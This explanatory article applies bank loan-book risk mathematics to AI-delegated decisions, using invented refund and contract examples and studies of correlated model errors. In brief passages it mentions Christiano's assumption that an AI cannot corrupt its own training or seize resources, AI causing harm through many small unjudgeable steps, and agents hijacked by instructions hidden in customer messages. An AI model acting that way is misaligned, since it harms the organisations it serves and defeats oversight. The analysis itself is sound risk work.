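# Measuring the combined risk of many decisions delegated to AI

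## What does it mean to treat an AI's decisions like a loan book?

Organisations increasingly delegate routine decisions to AI models, such as whether to refund a customer, whether to approve an invoice or which supplier's terms to accept. One model may make thousands or millions of these decisions in a year. Several writers have proposed that organisations measure the combined risk of these decisions in the way a bank measures the risk of its loan book, meaning all the loans it holds. The more obvious approach is to ask how much harm a single wrong decision could do and delegate the harmless kinds first. But bank managers can learn little from the size of a typical loan about whether the bank will survive. A bank can lend modest sums to a hundred thousand households, nearly all of them likely to repay, and still fail when a recession makes many of them miss payments in the same year. Bank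 risk managers therefore estimate how often loans go bad, how much the bank loses on each bad loan and how strongly bad loans cluster.

Treating an AI's decisions like a loan book is appealing because the AI's mistakes, like loan defaults, can cluster. Suppose a retailer changes its refund policy so that customers who return sale items get only store credit, and the model that handles refunds reads the new wording as allowing cash. The model will give the wrong answer to every customer who returns a sale item until somebody notices, though no single case would trouble the retailer. A hundred human clerks would also misread the policy now and then, but in different ways and on different days, and some would ask a colleague.

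Amazon Web Services already sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of AI customer service, recounts the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. The tribunal held the airline liable. The case concerned one customer, but a chatbot that gives one traveller the wrong rule will probably give it to others who ask the same question. The loan-book approach tries to count those repeated errors.

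### The terms, and their counterparts in lending

Banks split the loss they expect on a loan into three factors. The *probability of default* is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within some period, usually a year. The *exposure at default* is the amount the borrower owes when they default. The *loss given default* is the share of that amount the bank never gets back, after selling any collateral and collecting what it can. Multiplying the three gives the *expected loss*, the average loss the bank should plan for.

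The same split works for delegated decisions with small changes.

| Term | Meaning | Counterpart in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Decision class | A group of similar decisions delegated together, such as all refund requests | A segment of the book, such as all car loans |
| Error rate | The share of decisions in a class that are wrong | Probability of default |
| Loss per error | What one wrong decision costs after whatever can be recovered | Amount owed on one loan × loss given default |
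| Exposure | The most a class could lose in a period if every decision were wrong | Exposure at default for the whole segment, less recoveries |
| Expected loss | Error rate × exposure | Expected loss |
| Stakes rating | A grade given to a kind of decision by how much harm one wrong decision could do | None; the nearest thing would be grading loans by size alone |

Banks state exposure before recoveries and then apply the loss given default, whereas exposure here is already net of recoveries because the loss per error is. This difference is only bookkeeping. A more important difference is that a bank finds out about a default when the payments stop, but a company may never find out about a wrong refund, since a customer who gets money by mistake has little reason to complain. Somebody has to check a sample of decisions before the company has an error rate.

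### Two classes with the same expected loss

We use one invented example throughout, in which one model handles two decision classes for a company. It decides on a million refund requests a year and 500 supplier contracts.

| | Refunds | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Loss per error | $100 | $40,000 |
| Exposure | $100 million | $20 million |
| Error rate | 0.2% | 1% |
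| Wrong decisions in an average year | 2,000 | 5 |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Stakes rating | Low | High |

To calculate the refund column as a banker would, suppose the average wrongly paid refund is $125 and the company recovers a fifth of it. Exposure before recoveries is then $125 million, the loss given default is 80%, and the expected loss is 0.2% of 80% of $125 million, which is again $200,000.

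The company could lose five times as much on refunds as on contracts, even though the expected losses are equal. A manager who rates decisions by their individual stakes would still give refunds to the model first, because a wrong refund costs $100 and a bad contract costs $40,000. That instinct is reasonable, and it matches what companies fear. After a support bot at the coding-tool company Cursor went wrong, Sharon Goldman, then a reporter at Fortune, quoted a commentator who described businesses as "extremely worried that one incident of hallucination", combined with some destructive action, could do them deep damage. One such incident would do more damage in contracts. But if the model misread just one refund request in fifty for a year, it would get 20,000 refunds wrong and lose the company $2 million. To lose that much on contracts, it would have to get 50 of the year's 500 wrong.

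### Christiano's low-stakes setting

"Low stakes" also has a more demanding meaning in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the decisions in it, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. "Long" here is relative to the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. This definition therefore covers a stream of decisions and how quickly people can correct it, unlike a stakes rating, which covers one decision taken alone.

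Christiano's formal version accounts for how quickly developers can retrain the model. Suppose a system makes a sequence of T decisions. Let D be a bound on how much difference any one decision can make, and let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so the developers can train on everything up to decision t before the model has to make decision t + k. The system meets the low-stakes goal if its total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, stays within a constant multiple of D × k × √T. D × k is the total damage the model can do before anyone retrains it, and Christiano treats the goal as meaningful only where this is small compared with the total value at stake. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

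Under this formula, refunds no longer look like the safe class for the invented company. If the company needs a month to notice and correct a fault, k is about 83,000 decisions for refunds and about 42 for contracts. With D at $100 for refunds and $40,000 for contracts, the damage possible before correction is about $8.3 million for refunds and $1.7 million for contracts. Ignoring the constant, the bound improves on the worst case, in which every decision in the year is wrong, only if k is smaller than √T. Refunds therefore need faster correction, even though each decision is trivial. The company would have to correct refund faults within 1,000 decisions, or about nine hours, and contract faults within about 22 decisions, or sixteen days.

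Christiano wanted to separate one part of the alignment problem, choosing a good training objective, from the problem of a model doing something abrupt and irreversible. He was not trying to rank business tasks. In a low-stakes setting, the model may behave badly when its inputs change, but developers keep retraining it, so the harm stays small. He assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources in the meantime.

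Christiano also warned that such a world could still go very wrong. He imagined a society with so many safeguards that any large change had to arrive in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people did not understand what AI was doing, it could still do enormous harm through a thousand small steps that nobody could judge. This only partly resembles the refund case, where the retailer's errors are numerous and share a cause but are plain as soon as somebody looks. In Christiano's case, people cannot recognise the errors even when they look, so the delay k never ends. A loan-book measure depends on counting errors, so it cannot help with errors that nobody can recognise.

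### Who has proposed the loan-book treatment

There is no standard account of what it means to treat an AI's decisions like a loan book. The most literal version is *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a Cambridge mathematics student's essay for a risk-management prize. Hatmi takes the formula that bank regulators use for correlated defaults and tells the reader to "replace 'loan portfolio' with 'decision portfolio' and the mathematics is unchanged." The decisions are made by 200 simulated employees who increasingly defer to the same AI, so the AI influences the decisions without making them. In his main scenario, average errors fall by 38% while the worst-case quarterly loss rises by 56%. Both figures come from parameters he chose, and he labels the exercise a stress test, "not a forecast". The longest treatment is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal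 Reserve economists writing in their own names. It recasts the three factors used to estimate loan losses as the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach.

Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has worked out the part of this approach closest to a manager's daily use. The central page of his documentation site, *Delegation Risk*, multiplies the probability of each way a delegated task could go wrong by the damage it would do. The sum of these products is the task's Delegation Risk. An organisation then sets a risk budget, the most Delegation Risk it will accept in a month, and compares its total with that budget. Gooen wrote the site in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude. In *About This Site*, he describes it as exploratory, with formulas and numbers that are "illustrative, not validated". In *Introduction*, he cautions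 that Delegation Risk is only as good as the estimates that go into it.

His worked example is a research assistant built from three AI components.

| Component | What could go wrong | Probability | Damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Summariser | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
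| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |
| **Total** | | | | **$1,770** |

The assistant is within a budget of $2,000 a month, but the code deployer alone takes up 55% of it. The sum is useful here because it shows the manager which component is worth fixing. Gooen then adds a verifier that catches 99% of malicious deployments, which cuts their risk from $100 to $1, and he puts the new total at $671. That figure leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier doesn't reduce. By his own numbers the total is $1,671, so the verifier removes $99 of risk and leaves the largest risk unchanged. *5-Minute Introduction* applies the decision rule to a simpler example, a Slack bot with $56 a month of Delegation Risk against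 a budget of $500, and concludes, "Within budget. Ship it."

### What the sum leaves out

The sum of probability times damage gives the correct average loss whether or not errors happen together, because the average of a total equals the total of the averages. But it doesn't measure how far errors happen together, so it can mislead a manager who uses it to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose the model makes about 2,000 scattered errors in the refund class every year. Now suppose instead that it makes no errors for nine years, then misreads a rule in the tenth and gets 20,000 refunds wrong. In both cases, the error rate over the decade is 0.2% and the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Both would pass a budget of $250,000, even though the second includes a year that costs $2 million.

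Elsewhere on the site, Gooen does deal with correlation, but between safety checks rather than between decisions. In *Entanglements* he considers several checks applied in sequence. Three independent checks that each stop 90% of problems would together stop 99.9%, but checks that share blind spots might together stop only 95%, which makes the real risk 50 times the apparent one. The formulas in *Modeling Approaches* also cover correlation between checks, so they don't address the retailer's problem, in which one fault affects a million decisions. In *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* he collects much of the banking toolkit, including concentration limits and measures of extreme loss, and warns that finance assumes random failures while AI failures are systematic. The figure he compares with the budget does not yet account for this difference.

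Hatmi's essay contains a formula that shows how much is at stake in the omission. Suppose a class has n decisions and an error rate p, and let ρ be the pairwise error correlation, which expresses on a scale from 0 to 1 how much likelier one decision is to be wrong when another is wrong. The variance of the number of errors is then

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

The average number of errors, n × p, does not depend on ρ. In the variance, ρ is multiplied by almost the total number of decisions, so a tiny correlation has a large effect in a large class. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical year is from the average. The table gives the standard deviation for the invented company, with errors converted to dollars and the same correlation assumed in both classes.

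| Pairwise error correlation | Refunds: standard deviation of yearly loss | Contracts: standard deviation of yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,500 | $89,000 |
| 0.0005 | $100,000 | $99,000 |
| 0.01 | $447,000 | $218,000 |

If errors are independent, the stakes rating ranks the two classes correctly. A million small errors average out, so refunds lose close to $200,000 every year, while losses on the 500 contracts vary much more. At a correlation of 0.0005, losses in the two classes vary equally. At 0.01, which most people would still round to zero, refund losses vary twice as much as contract losses, though the expected loss of each class is still $200,000.

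## How is a bad year calculated?

A manager deciding how much the company could bear to lose needs a dollar figure for a very bad year as well as a standard deviation. Banks calculate this figure with a formula that the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek first derived in 1987 for loans that tend to default together. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) gives the full derivation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules for banks, based its 2004 capital rules for loans on this formula. Hatmi applied the same formula to decisions.

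### A hidden score for every decision

In Vasicek's model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when the loan is due. Companies tend to default in the same year because the same economy affects the value of all their assets. To apply the model to decisions, we give each decision a hidden score and count the decision as wrong if its score falls below a threshold. The score is only a device that nobody can look up, unlike the value of a company's assets, which an accountant could estimate. It may help to picture the score as the margin by which the AI gets the case right.

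The score of decision i has two parts:

X_i = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i

Y is the common factor, which has one value for the whole class all year. For refunds, it might stand for how well the model's reading of the policy fits the requests that arrive. Z_i is noise that affects only decision i, such as a blurred receipt or an oddly worded email. Y and all the Z_i are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation ρ sets how much of each score comes from the common factor. The weights are square roots so that their squares add up to 1. Each score then also follows the standard normal distribution, and any two scores have a correlation of exactly ρ.

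If ρ is 0, the common factor drops out and errors are independent. If ρ is 1, the noise drops out and all million refunds are right or wrong together, as if they were a single decision.

The threshold must produce the correct average error rate. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a value of x. A decision that is wrong with probability p needs a threshold of Φ⁻¹(p). This is −2.88 for refunds, which have an error rate of 0.2%, and −2.33 for contracts, which have an error rate of 1%.

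### The error rate in a given year

Now suppose that the common factor has taken some value y this year. A decision is wrong if √ρ × y + √(1 − ρ) × Z_i is below Φ⁻¹(p). Moving everything except the noise to one side, the decision is wrong if Z_i is below (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ). Because Z_i is standard normal, the probability of that is

p(y) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ) )

This is the conditional error rate, meaning the error rate in a year whose common factor is y. Once y is fixed, only the private noise is left, and it averages out over a million decisions. The share of refunds that go wrong will be almost exactly p(y), so the year's loss depends almost entirely on the common factor.

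The table shows what this means for refunds if the latent correlation is 0.20.

| Common factor | Years this bad or worse | Error rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84 in 100 | 0.01% | $10,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.065% | $65,000 |
| −1 | 1 in 6 | 0.33% | $330,000 |
| −2.33 | 1 in 100 | 2.0% | $2.0 million |
| −3.09 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | $4.7 million |

The expected loss is still $200,000 a year, but the loss in any given year is rarely close to that. The median loss is a third as large, and about three years in four are below average. If the factor is independent from year to year, a company with three years of records has a 42% chance that all three were below average. In that case, its managers would underestimate the error rate and could not detect the mistake from their records.

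### The bad-year formula

The error rate rises as the common factor falls. So the loss that the company exceeds only once in 1,000 years on average is the loss in a year when the common factor sits at its own one-in-1,000 low. That low is −Φ⁻¹(0.999), or −3.09. Putting it in place of y gives the formula that banks use:

bad-year error rate = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here p is the average error rate, ρ is the latent correlation, and 0.999 is the confidence level, the share of years that should be no worse. For refunds, √0.20 is 0.447, and 0.447 × 3.09 is 1.38. Adding the threshold of −2.88 gives −1.50, dividing by √0.80 gives −1.67, and Φ(−1.67) is about 4.7%. In the bad year the model gets about 47,000 refunds wrong instead of 2,000, and the company loses $4.7 million.

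If refund errors were independent, a one-in-1,000 year would bring about 2,140 errors, compared with the usual 2,000, and a loss of $0.21 million. Correlation multiplies that loss by 22. *Regulatory Capital Determination and Its Implications for Internal Ratings-Based Credit Risk Model* (Cao, 2012) makes the same point about banks. When the correlation ρ is 0, the formula returns the average rate, and the capital a bank must hold against unexpected losses falls to zero.

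The latent correlation of 0.20 is much higher than the pairwise error correlations in the previous section because it describes the hidden scores. When errors are as rare as 0.2%, two scores can be fairly closely related and still seldom fall below the threshold together. For refunds, a latent correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a pairwise error correlation of about 0.009.

Adding three standard deviations to the average understates a bad year for refunds. That shortcut assumes a bell curve, where 99.9% of outcomes lie below 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation for refunds is about $427,000, so the shortcut gives a bad year of $1.5 million. This is less than a third of the correct figure, which lies more than ten standard deviations above the average. Vasicek gives a similar example for loans, in which a lender needs capital to cover 11.0 standard deviations when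 the default probability is 1% and the correlation is 0.4.

### Why one year in a thousand

The $4.7 million is a *value at risk*, the loss that the company has only a small, stated probability of exceeding in a given period. The figure can't be interpreted without both the probability and the period, which here are 0.1% and one year.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the choice of 99.9%, which means that a bank should lose more than its capital only once in 1,000 years on average. The Committee admitted that this "might seem rather high", but some of what counted as capital absorbs losses poorly, and the Committee also wanted a margin for errors in the banks' own estimates. The one in 1,000 is therefore partly a safety allowance and should not be read as a literal forecast.

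The Committee splits the bad-year loss into the expected loss and the rest. Banks treat the expected loss as a running cost, covered by interest rates and provisions, and hold capital against the rest. For refunds, the company would budget for $0.2 million and need to be able to survive a further $4.5 million in losses.

### Five hundred contracts are not a large class

The formula assumes that private noise averages out completely, which is safe for a million refunds but not for 500 contracts. Suppose contracts have a latent correlation of 0.02, because each is worded differently and one misunderstanding is less likely to affect them all. The formula then gives a bad-year error rate of 2.8%, or about 14 wrong contracts and a loss of $0.56 million.

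Van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, derives a variance formula equivalent to Hatmi's and splits it into parts for chance scatter and the common factor. Scatter makes up 57% of the variance for contracts and about 0.01% for refunds. Van der Burgt then takes the number of standard deviations between an average year and a bad year in a very large class and applies it, with a small adjustment, to the real class, which has a wider spread. For contracts this gives a bad-year error rate of 3.8%, or about $0.75 million.

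The class is small enough that we can check the result directly, by working out the chance of each number of wrong contracts for every possible value of the common factor, then averaging over the factor. This gives 18 wrong contracts in a bad year and a loss of $0.72 million. The estimate from the formula for large classes was too low by more than a fifth.

Vasicek proposed his own correction, which raises ρ slightly when a portfolio is small. Osadchiy (2025), in *Granularity Shock*, argues that this correction is wrong because Vasicek applied an approximation that works for weak correlations to a case where the correlation is 1. The results for the contracts support his argument. Vasicek's correction gives only $0.59 million, while Osadchiy's gives $0.74 million.

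Banks mostly ignore the issue, with some reason. Van der Burgt simulated portfolios of 2 to 2,000 loans and found that the adjustment matters only below about 100 loans. But he used correlations of 0.16 to 0.24, at which the common factor has a much larger effect than the scatter. At a correlation of 0.02, the scatter still matters with 500 decisions. An organisation that delegates a few hundred important decisions a year should check that the large-class formula is accurate enough before using it.

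### How much rests on the correlation

Both correlations, 0.20 for refunds and 0.02 for contracts, are assumptions, based on a guess that refunds share their errors more than contracts do because they all depend on one reading of one policy. Real figures would have to come from records of errors, which the invented company does not have. The next table gives both classes the same correlation. Its contract column includes the chance scatter.

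| Latent correlation | Refunds: bad-year loss | Contracts: bad-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.21 million | $0.52 million |
| 0.02 | $0.68 million | $0.72 million |
| 0.10 | $2.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.20 | $4.7 million | $3.0 million |

As with the standard deviations, contracts are the more dangerous class only when the correlation is low. The two classes are nearly level at a correlation of 0.02, and above that refunds are worse, even without assuming a higher correlation for refunds than for contracts.

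For comparison, the Basel Committee set ρ at 0.04 for credit cards, 0.15 for mortgages and between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies, with the safest companies at the top of the range. It based the company figures on supervisors' records of defaults. For households, it chose the correlations that would reproduce the capital large banks already held and the variation in past losses. Although these comparisons aren't evidence about AI, the figure assumed for refunds falls within the range for large companies, and the one for contracts is lower than the Committee uses for any kind of loan.

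Banks have decades of default data and still struggle with this number. Tarashev and Zhu (2007), in *Modelling and calibration errors in measures of portfolio credit risk*, used simulated portfolios built from credit data on nearly 11,000 companies to test whether errors in the single-factor model came from its simplifications or its inputs. In large portfolios, assuming a single common factor made capital only 1% too low, and assuming a very large number of loans made it 5% too low. But each percentage point of error in the average correlation changed capital by roughly 8%. Estimating correlations from five to ten years of monthly data could put capital off by 30% to 45%.

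Assuming a bell curve caused a larger error. Tarashev and Zhu found that this assumption set capital 22% to 86% too low once they allowed for the way company values really fall together in a crisis. It could also understate the risk of delegated decisions, since the model's errors could cluster in ways that no bell curve describes. For instance, a single misread rule could cause many errors at once, rather than gradually more as conditions worsen.

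The model also holds ρ constant. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) lets it vary randomly over time. The calculations must then be done numerically, and in several cases the 99.9% value at risk came close to the loss of the entire portfolio. A varying ρ makes sense for an AI model, because an update might make a class's errors more correlated without changing how many there are.

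Giving the common factor one value a year assumes that a fault lasts all year. A company that finds and fixes faults within a month gets something closer to twelve separate draws, so a terrible January no longer makes the other eleven months worse. For that company the formula overstates how bad a bad year would be, which is another reason to care about the correction delay in Christiano's definition of low stakes.

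### When errors also cost more

The calculation multiplies a bad-year error rate by an ordinary loss per error. Banks know that this understates the loss, because when many borrowers default at once, the houses and factories that secured their loans lose value too, and the bank recovers less from each borrower. Cao points out that the simple formula would no longer hold if recoveries varied with defaults. To work around this, the Basel Committee asks banks for a loss given default that already reflects a downturn.

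Nagaraj and Lee built the same effect into a simulation of AI agents. They used Vasicek's hidden score, but in their version a low score means that somebody is attacking the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a customer's message. They simulated 500,000 customer sessions of 12 steps each and set the chance of an attack at 3%. During an attack, the chance that any one step does financial harm rises from 0.4% to 18%, the share of the harm the firm can recover drops from 85% to 25%, and the agent's reach grows two and a half times.

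Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach gives an expected loss of $838 a session. The simulated average was $1,775, more than twice as much, because the three factors get worse together. The 99.9% value at risk was about $373,000, or 210 times the simulated average. Nagaraj and Lee chose all these inputs, so the dollar amounts aren't evidence about real agents. But it follows from arithmetic that the average loss is higher when the factors get worse together. The same would happen with refund errors if the fault that multiplied them also made the money harder to recover, for example because it had gone to fraudsters who had learned about the fault.

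### Where value at risk goes wrong

Value at risk is the loss at the threshold of the worst cases, and it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that threshold could be. A company whose 99.9% value at risk is $4.7 million might lose $5 million in a year beyond the threshold, or it might lose everything. This has an odd consequence. Suppose a company has $2 million of exposure and can either put all of it on one AI model or split it equally between two unrelated ones. Each model has a 0.8% chance of failing completely in a given year and otherwise makes no mistakes.

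| | One model | Two independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Chance of losing anything | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Chance of losing $2 million | 0.8% | 0.0064% |
| Value at risk, 99% | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $1.6 million | $1.01 million |

Splitting the work makes the company 125 times less likely to lose everything, and any sensible manager would prefer it. But it also raises the chance of any loss from 0.8% to 1.6%. Because that is above the 1% threshold, the value at risk rises from zero to $1 million. A manager with a limit on value at risk would therefore have a reason to give all the work to one model.

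*Expected shortfall*, in the last row, is the average loss in a stated worst share of outcomes, here the worst 1%. With one model, the company loses $2 million in 0.8% of years and nothing in the rest, so its average loss in the worst 1% is $1.6 million. With two models, it loses $1 million in nearly all of the worst 1%, so expected shortfall is lower when the decisions are split.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four conditions that a measure of risk should meet, and calls a measure *coherent* if it meets all four.

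- *Monotonicity.* If one class never loses less than another, whatever happens, its measured risk must be at least as high.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a certain cost of $50,000 must raise the measured risk by exactly $50,000.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every loss must double the measured risk.
- *Subadditivity.* The risk of two classes together must be no more than the sum of their separate risks.

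Value at risk meets every condition except subadditivity. In the example, each half of the work has a value at risk of zero, but the two halves together have a value at risk of $1 million. Expected shortfall meets all four conditions.

The conditions can be disputed. Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity for AI agents because doubling a deployment can more than double the risk once human reviewers have more flagged actions than they can check. The theoretical flaw in value at risk may also seldom matter in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper based on theory and simulation, concludes that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone does not justify a more complicated measure.

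The flaw disappears in some models, including Vasicek's. If a single common factor drives both refunds and contracts, the worst year for one is also the worst year for the other, so the two values at risk add up. Gordy's result about when ratings are enough to set capital relies on this additivity. With several common factors, the values at risk no longer simply add up, though Tasche (2006), in *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework*, derives formulas for what each part contributes to the total. The trouble in the two-model example comes from rare, all-or-nothing failures, which are the kind one would worry about in an AI system.

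### Expected shortfall in the single-factor model

Osadchiy writes expected shortfall as the average of all the values at risk beyond the chosen level. In Vasicek's model that average has a closed form:

expected shortfall = exposure × Φ₂( Φ⁻¹(p), Φ⁻¹(0.001); √ρ ) / 0.001

Φ₂(a, b; r) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r fall below a and b respectively. Here the variables are a decision's hidden score and the common factor, which have correlation √ρ. So Φ₂ gives the probability that a decision is wrong and the year is among the worst 1 in 1,000. Dividing by 0.001, the probability of such a year, gives the probability that a decision is wrong in such a year.

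For refunds, expected shortfall is 6.4%, or $6.4 million, compared with a value at risk of $4.7 million. For contracts, including random variation, expected shortfall is about $0.8 million, compared with a value at risk of $0.72 million. The gap is wider for refunds because the common factor is stronger there, so losses that exceed the threshold can exceed it by a lot.

Bank regulators have moved in this direction for trading, where banks hold securities they mean to sell. According to *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods*, from Gooen's site, the Basel Committee's overhaul of the trading rules replaces value at risk with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The reasons it gives are that expected shortfall always gives credit for spreading risk and reflects how bad the losses past the threshold are.

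The 97.5% expected shortfall is about as strict as the 99% value at risk used before. If losses follow a bell curve, the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 2.5% of losses, is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the 99% value at risk is 2.33 above it. The new measure is noticeably higher only for portfolios with fatter tails, such as refunds, which have a 99% value at risk of $2.0 million and a 97.5% expected shortfall of $2.2 million. The capital rules for loans still use Vasicek's formula with value at risk at 99.9%.

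Nagaraj and Lee's simulation shows how much the choice between value at risk and expected shortfall can matter when some harm is irreversible. They set a limit of $2,500 on the financial harm in a session, measured at the 99% level. Before any safeguards, value at risk was about $17,000 and expected shortfall about $166,000. They then gradually added human review and the ability to undo actions. Value at risk eventually dropped below the limit, so the agent would have been approved by that measure. Expected shortfall stayed above the limit however much they added, because a few transfers of around $80,000 still got past the reviewers and nobody could recover the money.

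## How often do AI errors come together?

The invented company's bad-year loss on refunds could be $4.7 million or $0.68 million, depending on a latent correlation that it has only guessed. To replace the guess, it has to measure how often the AI's errors occur together. Nagaraj and Lee call fitting their models to data from deployed AI "the central open problem".

Researchers have published many measurements of AI error correlation since 2025, but most of them concern different models answering the same question. A company that uses one model for refunds needs to know whether that model is more likely to get one customer's refund wrong when it has got another's wrong. Neither correlation can be inferred from the other. Two suppliers' models might both misread blurred receipts, and so nearly always fail together, but if blurred receipts arrive at a steady rate, the number of errors will be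 about the same each year. Or one model might misread a new policy on sale items and get many refunds wrong when no other model does. Its errors would look independent of other models' errors and still cost the company millions.

### Different models, same question

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question on the Hugging Face leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

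Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company. They estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simulated market for a single asset, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

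None of these percentages can be used in the loan-book formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas losses depend on whether the decisions are wrong at all. Two models might rarely fail on the same question, yet give the same wrong answer whenever they do.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, come closer, because they estimated the latent correlation itself. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items in four tasks: checking facts against evidence, marking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. Like Vasicek, they assumed a hidden score with one part that the models share and one part private to each, and they worked out how strong the shared part must be to produce the observed votes.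 The latent correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. This average leaves out pairs in which one model approved or rejected nearly everything, since such votes contain too little information about correlation.

Other measurements also show substantial correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies an average pairwise error correlation of roughly 0.4.

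Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the three models' errors ran from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical between human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any blind spot. Some of the correlation probably comes from how hard the events were to predict.

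A smaller study looked for errors that models from different companies make with confidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models the same 46 graduate-level science questions. Of the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong, each Claude model also got between 12 and 15 wrong.

| Claude model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
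|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of at least that much agreement if the two models' wrong answers were unrelated. For the strongest Claude model, it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few questions, two or three answers could change the result in any row, and Ding notes that the answer key seems wrong for a few questions. The study adds some support to the larger ones but is not enough evidence on its own.

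### One model, the same question again

Asking one model the same question several times rarely produces usefully different answers. Li and Hai sampled each model three times at a setting that adds randomness to its answers. The latent correlation between samples had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking a majority vote barely reduced the loss.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent link to model size.

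Rewording the prompt does not reliably help either. Most of Ding's data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers per question. For 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who tried the question.

In the refund class, two customers who send essentially the same request will therefore nearly always get the same decision, right or wrong. The pairwise error correlation across the class depends largely on how many requests share the features that lead the model to make errors.

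### One model, different decisions

The most useful measurement for a decision book comes from industrial maintenance. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (*DiagnosticIQ*, 2026) turned 118 expert-written rules for equipment such as chillers and air handlers into thousands of multiple-choice questions, about 45 per rule. Each question describes the sensor readings that triggered a rule and asks for the likely cause or the right action. Questions under one rule are like refund requests under one policy clause, because they differ in detail but test the same understanding.

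If a model were equally likely to fail on every question, chance alone would make its accuracy vary from rule to rule with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The observed standard deviation, averaged over 30 models, was 22 points. Subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance and dividing the remainder by p × (1 − p), where p is the error rate, gives a correlation of roughly 0.2 between errors on two questions under the same rule.

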